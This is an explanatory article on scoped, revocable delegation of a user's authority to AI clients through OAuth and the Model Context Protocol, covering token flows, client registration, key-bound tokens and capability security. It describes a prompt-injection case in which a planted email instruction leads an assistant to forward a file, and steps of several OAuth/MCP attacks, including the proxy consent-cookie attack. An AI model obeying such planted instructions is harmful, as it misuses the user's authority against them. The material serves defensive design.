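# Scoped and Revocable Delegation of Human Authority to Multiple AI Clients

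## How people delegate authority to AI clients

In computing, a person delegates authority by letting a program do some of what that person may do, such as read a mailbox, move an appointment or change a file. The delegation is scoped if it has limits that the program cannot exceed, and revocable if the person can end it without disturbing anything else. Web services have offered both for more than a decade, at first mainly so that one site could fetch a user's data from another. People now use the same mechanisms to delegate authority to AI clients, which are applications that run an AI model and let it call tools on a user's behalf.

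An AI client reaches the user's data through a tool server, a service that offers data or actions to such clients. Several protocols can connect the two. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, ranked the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first in adoption. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 without requiring authentication, and a March 2025 revision added OAuth for connections over the web. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password.

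Suppose Ana uses a chat assistant, a coding agent and a scheduler, and each connects to her mail, calendar, file store and code repository. That makes twelve client–tool pairs, and the access she wants to allow differs among them. The scheduler has to write to the calendar but should have no access to the repository. The coding agent has to change code but doesn't need most of her mail. She wants the chat assistant to read widely but change almost nothing.

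### The case against shared credentials

Suppose one account covers all four tools and Ana types its password into all three clients. Everything works, but nothing separates the clients from one another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) argued against this arrangement when the typical third party was a photo-printing service, and its objections mostly apply to Ana's case too. Each client has to store the password, typically in clear text. Each gets access to everything the password opens, and Ana cannot limit any of them to certain data or a certain period. A break-in at any one client exposes the password and all the data behind it. To end the scheduler's access to her mail, one of the twelve client-tool pairs, she has to change the password, and then all twelve stop working. The draft that is to replace this standard, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt,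 Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can open accounts at unrelated ones.

The logs also don't identify who acted. If forty messages vanish from Ana's mailbox at two in the morning, the mail server records only that her account deleted them. Ana or any of the three clients could have done it.

An API key, a long random string that a service accepts in place of a username and password, solves only part of this problem. Ana's password stays private, and the service may let her restrict the key. But a key shared by three clients must carry every permission that any of them needs. The scheduler can therefore change code because the coding agent needs to, and Ana still cannot cancel the key for one client without cancelling it for all three.

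Many organisations still share credentials among agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 43% of organisations ran AI agents under shared service accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity. These categories overlap because many organisations do more than one of these things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites similar figures from another source: 45.6% use shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

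Baron's best-known figure, from the report's summary, is that 68% of organisations cannot distinguish agent activity from human activity. It deserves more caution, because it counts every respondent who could not do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) discloses that the survey sampled 228 IT and security professionals, and that its sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents and helped to write the questionnaire. Borrowed identities are plainly common, but how badly they damage the record is less certain.

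Measurements of tool servers do not depend on what respondents believe about their own systems. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues probed the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% relied on a static token or API key, and 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher share without OAuth, 380 of 414 audited servers. The samples differ, and outsiders can audit open servers more easily than closed ones, which probably explains part of the gap. In both studies, most servers did not use OAuth, the mechanism that would let Ana treat her clients separately.

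### What OAuth puts in place of the password

OAuth gives each client its own credentials, which are weaker than Ana's. It involves four parties. Ana is the user, or "resource owner" in OAuth's terms. The scheduler is the client, and the calendar is the tool server, which OAuth calls the "resource server." The authorization server obtains Ana's consent and issues tokens.

When the scheduler first needs the calendar, it sends Ana to the authorization server. She signs in there, so the scheduler never handles her password, and she approves the request. The authorization server now has a grant, which is a record of one user's permission to one client. (OAuth texts also use "authorization grant" to mean the credential that the client exchanges for its first token.) Based on the grant, the authorization server issues an access token. The scheduler sends this token with every request, and the calendar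 checks it before answering.

Access tokens are usually short-lived, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens, so that Ana doesn't have to approve access again each time one expires. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to a tool server. The new access tokens can have the same scope as the old ones or a narrower one.

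A scope is a named limit on what a token permits, such as files:read, which lets a client open files but not change them. OAuth doesn't define any scope names. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server defines them, the client requests the ones it wants, and the tool server has to enforce them. A scope therefore protects Ana only as far as the tool server checks it, and she can choose only among limits that have been defined.

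MCP adopts these roles almost unchanged. In its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the MCP server is the OAuth resource server, the MCP client is the OAuth client, and the authorization server may run alongside the tool server or separately. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) illustrates the split with a desktop assistant that fetches a slide deck from a company file store. The authorization server establishes who the user is and what she granted, and the file store checks whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the call. One authorization server can also issue tokens for several tool servers, so Ana doesn't necessarily have to sign in at four different places to use her four tools.

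Ana's clients may still end up sharing secrets in another way. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and a tool server running locally on the user's machine should take its credentials from the environment (the computer's settings) instead of using OAuth. If her coding agent starts a repository server on her laptop, the server may well use a key she saved there months ago. If her chat assistant starts the same server with the same settings, it will use the same key. The two clients then share one credential again, probably without Ana having decided that they should.

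### Acting for Ana and appearing to be Ana

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what they may do. OAuth handles authorization, and Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that it is not an authentication protocol. The authorization server must still authenticate Ana before it can treat an approval as hers.

South separates authenticating an AI client's software from authenticating its human user. The first confirms that the program is the client it claims to be, while the second must come with evidence that the user intends to delegate these particular permissions. Neither determines whether a given action is allowed. A calendar service may verify that a request comes from Ana's scheduler, acting for Ana, and still have to refuse it if it would delete the whole calendar. Permission for one action also does not imply permission for another. In *Rethinking Access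 Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that one token can be traded for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation, which differ in how the client appears to the tool server. Under impersonation, the program has the user's rights within some defined context, and nobody there can tell it apart from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it is acting for the user. If a scheduler moves Ana's meeting, her calendar log reads "Ana moved the meeting" under impersonation and "the scheduler, acting for Ana, moved the meeting" under delegation.

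Delegation differs from impersonation in whether others can see that a program is acting for the user, not in how much the program may do. Even if an authorization server restricts an impersonating token to one action in the next minute, whoever receives it will still take the program for Ana. Delegation usually works through a composite token, which carries information about both the user and the acting program. The authorization server and its configuration determine whether one is issued. OAuth therefore allows delegation but does not guarantee it, whereas clients that share a user's password can only impersonate the user. South found that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and argued for explicit "on-behalf-of" arrangements instead.

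### Why AI clients strain the system

Hardt's printing service did only one thing, so there was little doubt about what it would do with a customer's photos once it had access to them. Ana's clients differ from it in several ways that affect how much her approval means.

AI clients choose their actions at run time. Ana might ask the chat assistant to prepare a project summary and send it to a customer. The assistant could use only the file store, search her mail as well, or send the documents to an outside service for processing. Each route uses different data and discloses it to different parties. Zhou and Zhang observe that permission for one route need not cover another, yet the user typically delegates before anyone, including the agent, has chosen a route. A narrow grant may stop the work halfway, while a broad one permits routes she would have refused. Her instructions are also less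 precise than those ordinary software receives. South notes that a click on a button clearly records what someone wanted, whereas an agent may have to infer the limits of its authority from a forwarded email thread and a sentence of instruction.

AI clients also read text that other people wrote. The chat assistant reads Ana's email, and anyone can email her. A message may contain facts that should affect what the assistant does next, such as a customer's new address, or instructions that somebody planted to steer the model (prompt injection). Zhou and Zhang write that such information can influence an agent's decisions without granting it any authority. That is the right rule, but a token does not enforce it. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to forward a file, and the assistant has permission to forward files, the request arrives with a valid token and the correct scope.

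AI clients do much of their work after the user has left. OAuth captures consent once, when the user makes the grant, and Dissanayaka notes that the agent may then act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. For example, the scheduler may be rearranging Thursday's meetings because of something Ana approved in March. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that business software has run background jobs on users' authority for years, but he expects agents to make the pattern more common and more visible.

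Finally, agents hand work to other agents. The coding agent may start one helper to run tests and another to review the result, though Ana approved neither. South lists this among the unsolved problems because there is no clear way to narrow permissions at each step in the resulting chain of authority.

People who work on these standards disagree about how serious these problems are. Tabata holds that MCP doesn't need a fundamentally new model, only consistent use of practices that companies already have. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems designed for humans have "collapsed" under agents and that their replacement must be designed from first principles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaned towards existing tools in February 2026, when it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,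 to seek comments on a project to apply current identity standards to agents.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Otsuka and colleagues concede that OAuth handles single-hop delegation well, and South finds that it works within one organisation's systems while the user is present. Most of Ana's twelve pairs are single hops of this kind, and OAuth is sound for them. But it does not establish whether she wanted a permitted action, and it offers less support once her clients pass work on.

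### What a grant has to settle

Ana has to answer the same six questions for each of the twelve pairs when she grants authority. She might answer them as follows for the coding agent and the code repository.

| Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Which client? | The coding agent, and neither of her other two clients |
| Which resource? | The repository for her current project |
| Which actions? | Read the code and propose changes, but not merge or delete |
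| Until when? | Friday evening |
| How can she undo it? | She removes the coding agent at the authorization server, and her other clients carry on |
| What may the client pass on? | Read access, to a helper that runs the tests |

OAuth has a standard way to record some of these answers. The authorization server issues each token to a particular client, with a scope and normally an expiry time. The last row is harder because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Unless something else prevents it, the coding agent can pass its token to its helper, which can then propose changes to the code as well as read it.

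## How each AI client gets its own grant

Ana's coding agent runs on her laptop, and her code repository sits behind a remote tool server that the agent has never contacted. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 specification, sets out how the agent gets a working token for that server without Ana copying a key between them.

1. The coding agent sends the repository a request without a token. The repository replies with HTTP status 401, which means that the caller needs authorization, and usually includes the address of a metadata file and the scope that the request needs.
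2. The coding agent reads the file to learn which authorization server the repository trusts. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for the later steps and the security features that the server supports.
3. The coding agent obtains a client ID, the name by which the authorization server knows it.
4. The coding agent opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the scope, the repository's address and a redirect address, which is where the browser should go once Ana has decided.
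5. Ana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorization code, which works only once.
6. The coding agent picks up the code and exchanges it, directly with the authorization server, for an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
7. The coding agent repeats its first request with the access token attached. The repository checks the token and runs the tool.

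Ana takes part only in step 5, unless the coding agent later needs a wider scope and has to ask her again. Her other clients go through the same steps separately, and each needs a different token for each tool, so her twelve client-tool pairs have twelve tokens. A thief who steals the scheduler's calendar token can do only what the scheduler could do in the calendar.

### What each check stops

The authorization code is the weak point in this flow, because it travels through a browser and whoever exchanges it gets Ana's access. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code on its way back to the client. Before step 4 the coding agent generates a random string, the verifier, and computes

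challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The client puts the challenge in the browser link and keeps the verifier secret until step 6. The authorization server then hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge. Another program that intercepts the code cannot exchange it for a token, because it can't feasibly recover the verifier from the hash. A weaker method, "plain", uses the verifier itself as the challenge, which reveals it to anyone who sees the link. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to use the hashed method if they can, and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE support.

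An attacker can also write the link in step 4 and send it to Ana. The sign-in page is genuine, so she may well approve, and if the link contains the attacker's redirect address, the code goes there. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker generated the verifier. Exact redirect matching prevents this attack because the authorization server rejects any redirect address that doesn't exactly match one on record for that client.

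Zhou and colleagues tested both defences on 119 live servers. On 81 of them, the authorization server accepted requests that had no PKCE challenge or used the plain method. On 28, it accepted altered redirect addresses, and 15 of those accepted an address on a different domain. One server, which let AI tools edit and delete documents in a workspace, had both faults. An attacker could send a user a link with a foreign redirect address and no challenge, collect the code and take over the account. Exact redirect matching would have stopped this attack. Zhou and colleagues blame the combination of faults, but the attacker could easily have supplied their own challenge if the server had required one.

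All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and they had 325 in total. But they are not a representative sample of MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues started from 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, the feature in which they found the most flaws. They also had to drop 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the researchers out, so the sample probably excludes many of the better-guarded ones.

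The resource parameter protects the token rather than the code. In steps 4 and 6, the client names the tool server it wants to use, and the authorization server records that server in the token as its audience. The tool server must reject any token with a different audience. Suppose an attacker has taken control of Ana's calendar server, which receives a token from the scheduler with every call. If her file store trusts the same authorization server and doesn't check the audience, the attacker can present the scheduler's token there and may get her files. The same rule prohibits a tool server from forwarding a client's token to other services.

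Audience binding depends on the authorization server, and some widely used products don't fully support it. Clients must send the resource parameter even if the server doesn't support it. Zuplo, an API management vendor, compared identity providers in July 2026 and found no support for the parameter in Amazon Cognito or Keycloak, and partial support in Auth0. Keycloak's operators can still set the audience through scopes, but they have to configure this themselves.

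The issuer check protects against a dishonest authorization server. Ana's coding agent may use several authorization servers for different tools. In a mix-up attack, one of them tricks the client into sending it a code that another, honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this either, because the client sends the dishonest server the verifier along with the code. Before opening the browser, the client must record which authorization server it expects a response from. The response should identify its issuer in the iss parameter, and the client compares that value character by character with the recorded issuer before sending the code.

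Dissanayaka points out that clients must now make this comparison whenever iss is present, whereas the previous version only encouraged it. A gap remains because the client may proceed if the authorization server neither advertises nor sends iss. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect a future version to require every authorization server to send it.

### Three ways to register a client

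In step 3, the authorization server has to get the name to show Ana and the redirect addresses the coding agent may use. *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol* (Carleton, 2025) explains why MCP makes this difficult. In ordinary OAuth, an application's developer chooses the services it connects to and can register with each one. In MCP, users paste in the address of any tool server they like, so the developer may never have heard of the authorization server behind it.

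Pre-registration suits a client and server that already have a relationship, such as a company's own assistant and file store. The developer registers the client by hand and builds the client ID into it, or Ana registers it herself and types the ID into the client's settings. Nobody can do this for every combination of client and server.

Dynamic registration automates the process by having the client post its name and redirect addresses to an open endpoint, which returns a new client ID. Carleton lists three practical problems with this. The same application on a Windows laptop and a Mac becomes two clients, so an administrator may see thousands of records for one product. The endpoint lets strangers write to the authorization server's database. The server also has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired.

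The security problem is that each client describes itself. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 114 let an anonymous caller register any redirect address. An attacker can register a client with an address they control and send Ana a link. Exact redirect matching doesn't stop this, because the attacker's address is the one on record. The only remaining safeguard is Ana's reading of the consent page. The July 2026 specification deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers.

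Its replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client ID is now the web address of a short file in which the developer lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. When a request arrives, the authorization server fetches this file and checks that the ID in it matches the file's address and that the request's redirect address is on the list. An attacker can copy the file to another domain, but the client ID will then show that domain, and the authorization server can choose to accept only domains it trusts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the OAuth standards, adopted the idea as a working draft in 2025.

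| | Pre-registration | Dynamic registration | Metadata document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the client's details? | The developer or user, in advance | The client, when it connects | The developer, at an address they control |
| What does the client ID cover? | The client at one authorization server | Usually one installation at one authorization server | Every copy of the application, at any authorization server that supports the method |
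| When should a client use it? | First, if it already has an ID | Only if the other two are unavailable | When it has no pre-registered ID |

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets the order of preference. The July version also requires clients to store each ID under the name of the authorization server that issued it, and never to try it at another. Metadata documents avoid this bookkeeping, but they make the authorization server fetch an address supplied by a stranger, who could point it at a private page inside the server's network.

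Neither automatic method had wide support when Obsidian Security, a company that protects business software, tested for them. Its post *When MCP Meets OAuth* found dynamic registration at 27 of 660 authorization server endpoints, which is the source of the often-reported 4%. In a separate test, 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported metadata documents. The post appeared after the November 2025 specification and doesn't explain how the company chose the endpoints.

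Zhou and colleagues got a very different result, finding that 1,118 of 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth (46%) advertised dynamic registration. The two figures probably describe different machines. According to Obsidian Security, most software companies run authorization servers that don't accept dynamic registrations, so they put an MCP server in front that does. This MCP server then connects to the company's authorization server as one pre-registered client.

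That arrangement undoes part of the separation Ana wanted. Her three clients have separate grants at the MCP server, but the company's authorization server recognizes only one client and can show her only one grant. Attackers have also exploited the shared identity to bypass her consent. Of the 119 servers in the other study, 81 used a similar second authorization to pass requests to an outside service.

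### Impostors on the same computer

Metadata documents protect a web application better than they protect the coding agent on Ana's laptop. A web application's redirect address is on its developer's domain, so the authorization code goes to the developer. A desktop program usually listens on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so its metadata document lists a localhost address. Any other program on the laptop can also listen there and could receive the code.

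Suppose Ana installs a malicious program. It opens her browser with the coding agent's client ID, which is public, and a PKCE challenge of its own. The authorization server fetches the genuine metadata document, finds the localhost address on the list and shows Ana the coding agent's real name. She approves, and the malicious program receives the code. Giving the coding agent a password wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would have to ship it in every copy of the agent, where anyone could extract it.

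The specification requires authorization servers to show the redirect address's hostname, and recommends a warning if a client uses only localhost. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 72 of 119 servers didn't show the redirect address. Showing it can help Ana notice a redirect to a foreign domain, but "localhost" looks the same whether the coding agent or an impostor is listening. The warning can alert her to the risk without identifying which program is asking.

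Carleton proposes a signed software statement as a remedy. The developer's server signs the user in, then issues a short-lived statement that the request comes from the developer's client. The authorization server verifies this statement with the developer's public key. An impostor would have to break into the developer's systems or get through the sign-in. Operating systems could offer stronger proof by attesting to the program itself, but Carleton describes this as future work.

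### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

The July 2026 specification uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so a malicious program that can read the coding agent's stored token doesn't need to impersonate the agent. Tokens can leak from laptops, logs and caches. Most thieves couldn't use a stolen token if it worked only with a secret key.

Under Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard since September 2023, the authorization server ties each token to the client's public key. The client must sign a fresh proof with the matching private key for every request, according to WorkOS, an identity vendor. A thief who has only the token can't produce this proof. The IETF's *RFC 9449* presents DPoP as a second line of defence against unexpected leaks and also requires an encrypted connection.

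*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the same result by signing the web request itself. The signature covers the request's method, full address and token, and can also cover its content. It includes the time and a random value. The tool server rejects a signature that is more than about 30 seconds old or reuses a random value, so an eavesdropper can't record a request and send it again.

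A client can present its key when it requests a token, or publish the key beforehand in its metadata document. Publishing the key ties the token to the client's public identity. This suits clients that run on a developer's own servers, but not Ana's coding agent, because every copy would need the same private key. The coding agent can instead generate a key on her laptop, which protects its tokens from theft but doesn't prove which program requested them.

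Key-bound tokens already work with MCP. *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, 2025) presents a working tool server that requires them. MCP's maintainers are still finalising their own DPoP specification, according to their roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They plan the next release for 30 March 2027 but have not firmly committed to its contents.

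Key binding would make it harder for Ana's coding agent to hand its repository token to a helper, because the helper would also need the private key or would have to ask the coding agent to sign each request. It wouldn't protect Ana from a planted instruction, because a coding agent misled by an attacker can still sign the harmful request.

### Client identity is not agent identity

A client ID identifies an application, and one application may run several agents. If Ana's coding agent starts one helper to run tests and another to review the results, both helpers' requests carry the same client ID. Dissanayaka stresses that a metadata document identifies the client without authenticating any particular agent instance. The repository's log can therefore show that Ana's coding application deleted a branch, but not which agent did it.

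*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft, proposes naming the agent separately. The client identifies the agent that wants access by adding a requested_actor parameter to the link in step 4. The authorization server must recognise that agent. If the server shows a consent screen, the screen should name the client, the agent and the scopes, so Ana could approve the test runner and refuse the reviewer. The resulting code works only for that combination of user, client and agent.

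In step 6 the client must also send an actor token, which authenticates the agent. The authorization server issues an access token only if this agent is the one Ana approved. The access token identifies the user, the client and the agent. In the draft's example, the `act` field identifies the agent as "actor-finance-v1".

The draft leaves out how an agent gets its actor token. It also assumes that the authorization server already knows the agent, which is reasonable for a permanent finance agent but awkward for a helper that the coding agent starts and discards within about a minute. Someone would first have to give each helper an identity or let all helpers of one type share one.

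The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission that expired in February 2026. Others have since taken up the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) argues that OAuth has useful parts for describing delegated agents but no consistent way to combine them. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) makes agent identity one of the protocol's priorities. Soria Parra writes that MCP's current flow assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for users who aren't present. For now, a tool server that follows the July 2026 specification can distinguish Ana's three clients from each other but has no standard way to distinguish the agents within a single client.

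### Servers that still rely on static keys

These protections apply only where a tool server uses the flow. The Model Context Protocol makes the flow optional and advises against it for local servers, so a client on Ana's laptop can comply fully with the specification and still use a permanent key.

The best available measure of static keys comes from a survey of remote servers by Zhou and colleagues. Of the 4,740 servers that required authentication, 2,312 (49%) relied on a static token or API key. The true share across all Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers is probably higher, because the survey used two internet search engines, which cannot find local servers and may miss those on private networks. MCP's maintainers acknowledge in their November roadmap that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

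Ana can keep the clients partly separate by creating a different key for each one, if the service lets her. She would then have to do by hand much of what the authorization server does in OAuth: choose each key's limits, remember which client has which key, and cancel the right key when she stops using a client.

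## Confused deputies and capability-based security

A program can hold a valid grant and still use it for the wrong person. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the use of language features in a file called STAT, in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. One customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

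Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote debugging output for the customer and statistics for Tymshare, but it could not tell the operating system which of them a given request was for.

Hardy also explained why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but its programmers had written the code before SYSX existed, and some people could legitimately write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but somebody would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use. That would have stopped this customer, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last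 wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Access-control lists and capabilities

An access-control list records, for each resource, who may use it and how. With such a list on BILL, the overwrite happens in four steps:

1. The customer gives the compiler a piece of text, the name BILL.
2. The compiler asks the operating system to open the file with that name for writing.
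3. The operating system looks for the compiler on BILL's list.
4. It finds the compiler there and opens the file.

The system doesn't check the customer's own rights. Requiring both the customer and the compiler to have permission would protect BILL, but it would also stop the compiler from recording statistics, because customers have no right to write to STAT.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler then uses its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. The customer can't direct that output to BILL, because they have no capability to it and the system doesn't open files by name,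 so the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden files.

Hardy's compiler misused ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. If a program cannot specify which permission it is using, it cannot limit each permission to its intended purpose.

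Both styles exist on ordinary computers. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two names. To open whatever files the user might name, `cp` needs access to all the user's files.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the command shell open both files first. The program `cat` receives two open files and needs nothing else.

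On most computers, `cat` still runs with all the user's authority, although it doesn't need it. Ana's coding agent usually works like `cp`. It runs under her account on her laptop and opens whatever files the model specifies.

### How a program acquires a capability

The idea of capabilities predates Hardy's story. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which described a design for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could, for example, only read it or also write to it. A program referred to an object by its entry's position in the list, so it could not refer to anything that wasn't listed.

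The design also let a program start another program with less authority than its own. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of these machines, the new program began with an empty list, and the program that started it could add only capabilities from its own list. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first working version on a PDP-1 minicomputer, which students used until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago began a more ambitious machine in 1967 but never finished it. Its design kept capabilities and ordinary data in separate parts of memory so that programs could not create capabilities by editing data.

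Later researchers restated these ideas as the object-capability model. In this model, a program consists of objects that can affect one another only by sending messages along references, and each reference to something other than plain data is a capability. An object can acquire a reference in four ways:

- **Initial conditions.** The object already has the reference when the system starts.
- **Parenthood.** An object that creates another receives the only reference to it.
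- **Endowment.** The creator gives the new object some of its own references.
- **Introduction.** An object with references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other.

Miller and Shapiro sum up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can create one. Suppose Ana's coding agent starts a test runner and gives it a reference only to the project's test folder. The runner cannot reach her mail, whatever code it executes, as long as the system closes every other route. An administrator can confirm this by checking the references, without reading the runner's code.

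### Three objections and the replies

If capabilities work this well, it is fair to ask why most systems use access-control lists. Miller and colleagues respond to three common reasons.

Miller and colleagues reject the claim that access-control lists and capabilities are equivalent. Both can record the same permissions. Ana's twelve client-tool pairs, for example, fit in a table with a row for each client and a column for each tool. An access-control list stores a column (which clients may use the calendar), and a capability list, or C-list, stores a row (which tools the scheduler may use). But they argue that the table is only a snapshot and leaves out how programs refer to resources and how permissions change. If the permission is stored with the resource, a program needs some other way to name that resource, and Tymshare's customer exploited this separation. An access-control list must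 also name everyone it admits, so administrators tend to list user accounts, which rarely change, instead of individual running programs. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, prefer capabilities for AI agents for much the same reason, since agents may be numerous and short-lived.

Critics have also argued that capabilities spread uncontrollably because whoever has one can give it away. Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that a program with access to secrets could pick up a capability that a less trusted program had left in shared memory, and use it to write the secrets where others could read them. Miller and colleagues accept that this works if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. They reply that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, and that an object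 can pass a capability only to an object it can already reach.

The owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary, called a revocable forwarder, instead of the capability itself, and later switch the forwarder off. This answers the remaining objection, that nobody can take a capability back.

These replies did not persuade everyone. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes in a mailing-list thread about the paper, thought it made excellent points but "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension to the original model. *Paradigm Regained* largely meets that criticism, because it builds revocation and confinement from functions already in the 1966 design. But the reply about confinement relies on keeping capabilities separate from data, which OAuth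 doesn't do.

### How far an access token resembles a capability

An access token has some properties of a capability. Ana's scheduler cannot forge one, and it has to choose which token to present with each request. The calendar doesn't accept a request merely because it came from Ana's laptop.

A token is also a string of text, however, and can be copied anywhere text can, including into a log or an email. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of authority to a physical key that anyone can copy and pass on. They agree with the objection that such keys can spread uncontrollably. Binding a token to a secret key makes it harder for a thief to use, but doesn't prevent a client that has been misled from misusing its own token.

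Most tokens also don't name a particular resource. A token with the scope files:read typically opens every file that Ana's grant covers, and the client specifies the file it wants in a separate request argument. The chat assistant may have taken that file's name from Ana or from an email that a stranger sent her. The file store has no way to distinguish the two cases and accepts the token in both. If the name came from the stranger, the Tymshare problem recurs, because the request uses Ana's authority on a file the stranger chose. Macaroons and other tokens that a client can narrow before use come closer to true capabilities.

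### The MCP proxy attack

OAuth can also produce a confused deputy while issuing tokens. The risk arises with an MCP proxy server, which connects AI clients to a service that has its own authorization server. Suppose Ana's AI clients reach her file store this way. They register with the proxy, which is itself a client of the file store.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that becomes possible when four conditions all hold:

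- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the file store's authorization server, whichever AI client it is serving.
- The proxy allows dynamic registration, so strangers can register clients.
- The file store's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, and doesn't ask again while the cookie is there.
- The proxy doesn't ask for the user's consent to each AI client before it sends the user on to the file store.

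The attack then runs as follows:

1. Ana connects her chat assistant to the proxy. The proxy sends her browser to the file store's authorization server, where she approves. The server sets a cookie that records her consent to the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
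4. Ana clicks. Her browser arrives at the file store's authorization server with a request under the proxy's client ID, along with the cookie. The server recognises the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The server sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a file store token. The proxy then creates an authorization code of its own and sends Ana's browser, with that code, to the attacker's website.
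6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can now call the proxy as Ana.

The attacker never sees the file store's token and doesn't need it, because the proxy will use it on request. The proxy is the deputy, since it holds Ana's authority over her files and uses it for a client she has never heard of.

The cookie works as ambient authority because a browser attaches it automatically when it visits the file store's authorization server, no matter who wrote the link. The cookie is evidence that Ana approved the proxy, but it doesn't identify which AI client the proxy is serving. Neither exact redirect matching nor PKCE helps, because the attacker registered the client and started the request.

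Storing consent per client interrupts the attack between steps 3 and 4. The proxy must keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the file store. The attacker's client isn't on Ana's list, so the proxy shows her its own consent page. That page must name the client, list the file store permissions it requests and show the redirect address. If Ana declines, her browser never reaches the file store's authorization server, so the old cookie has no effect.

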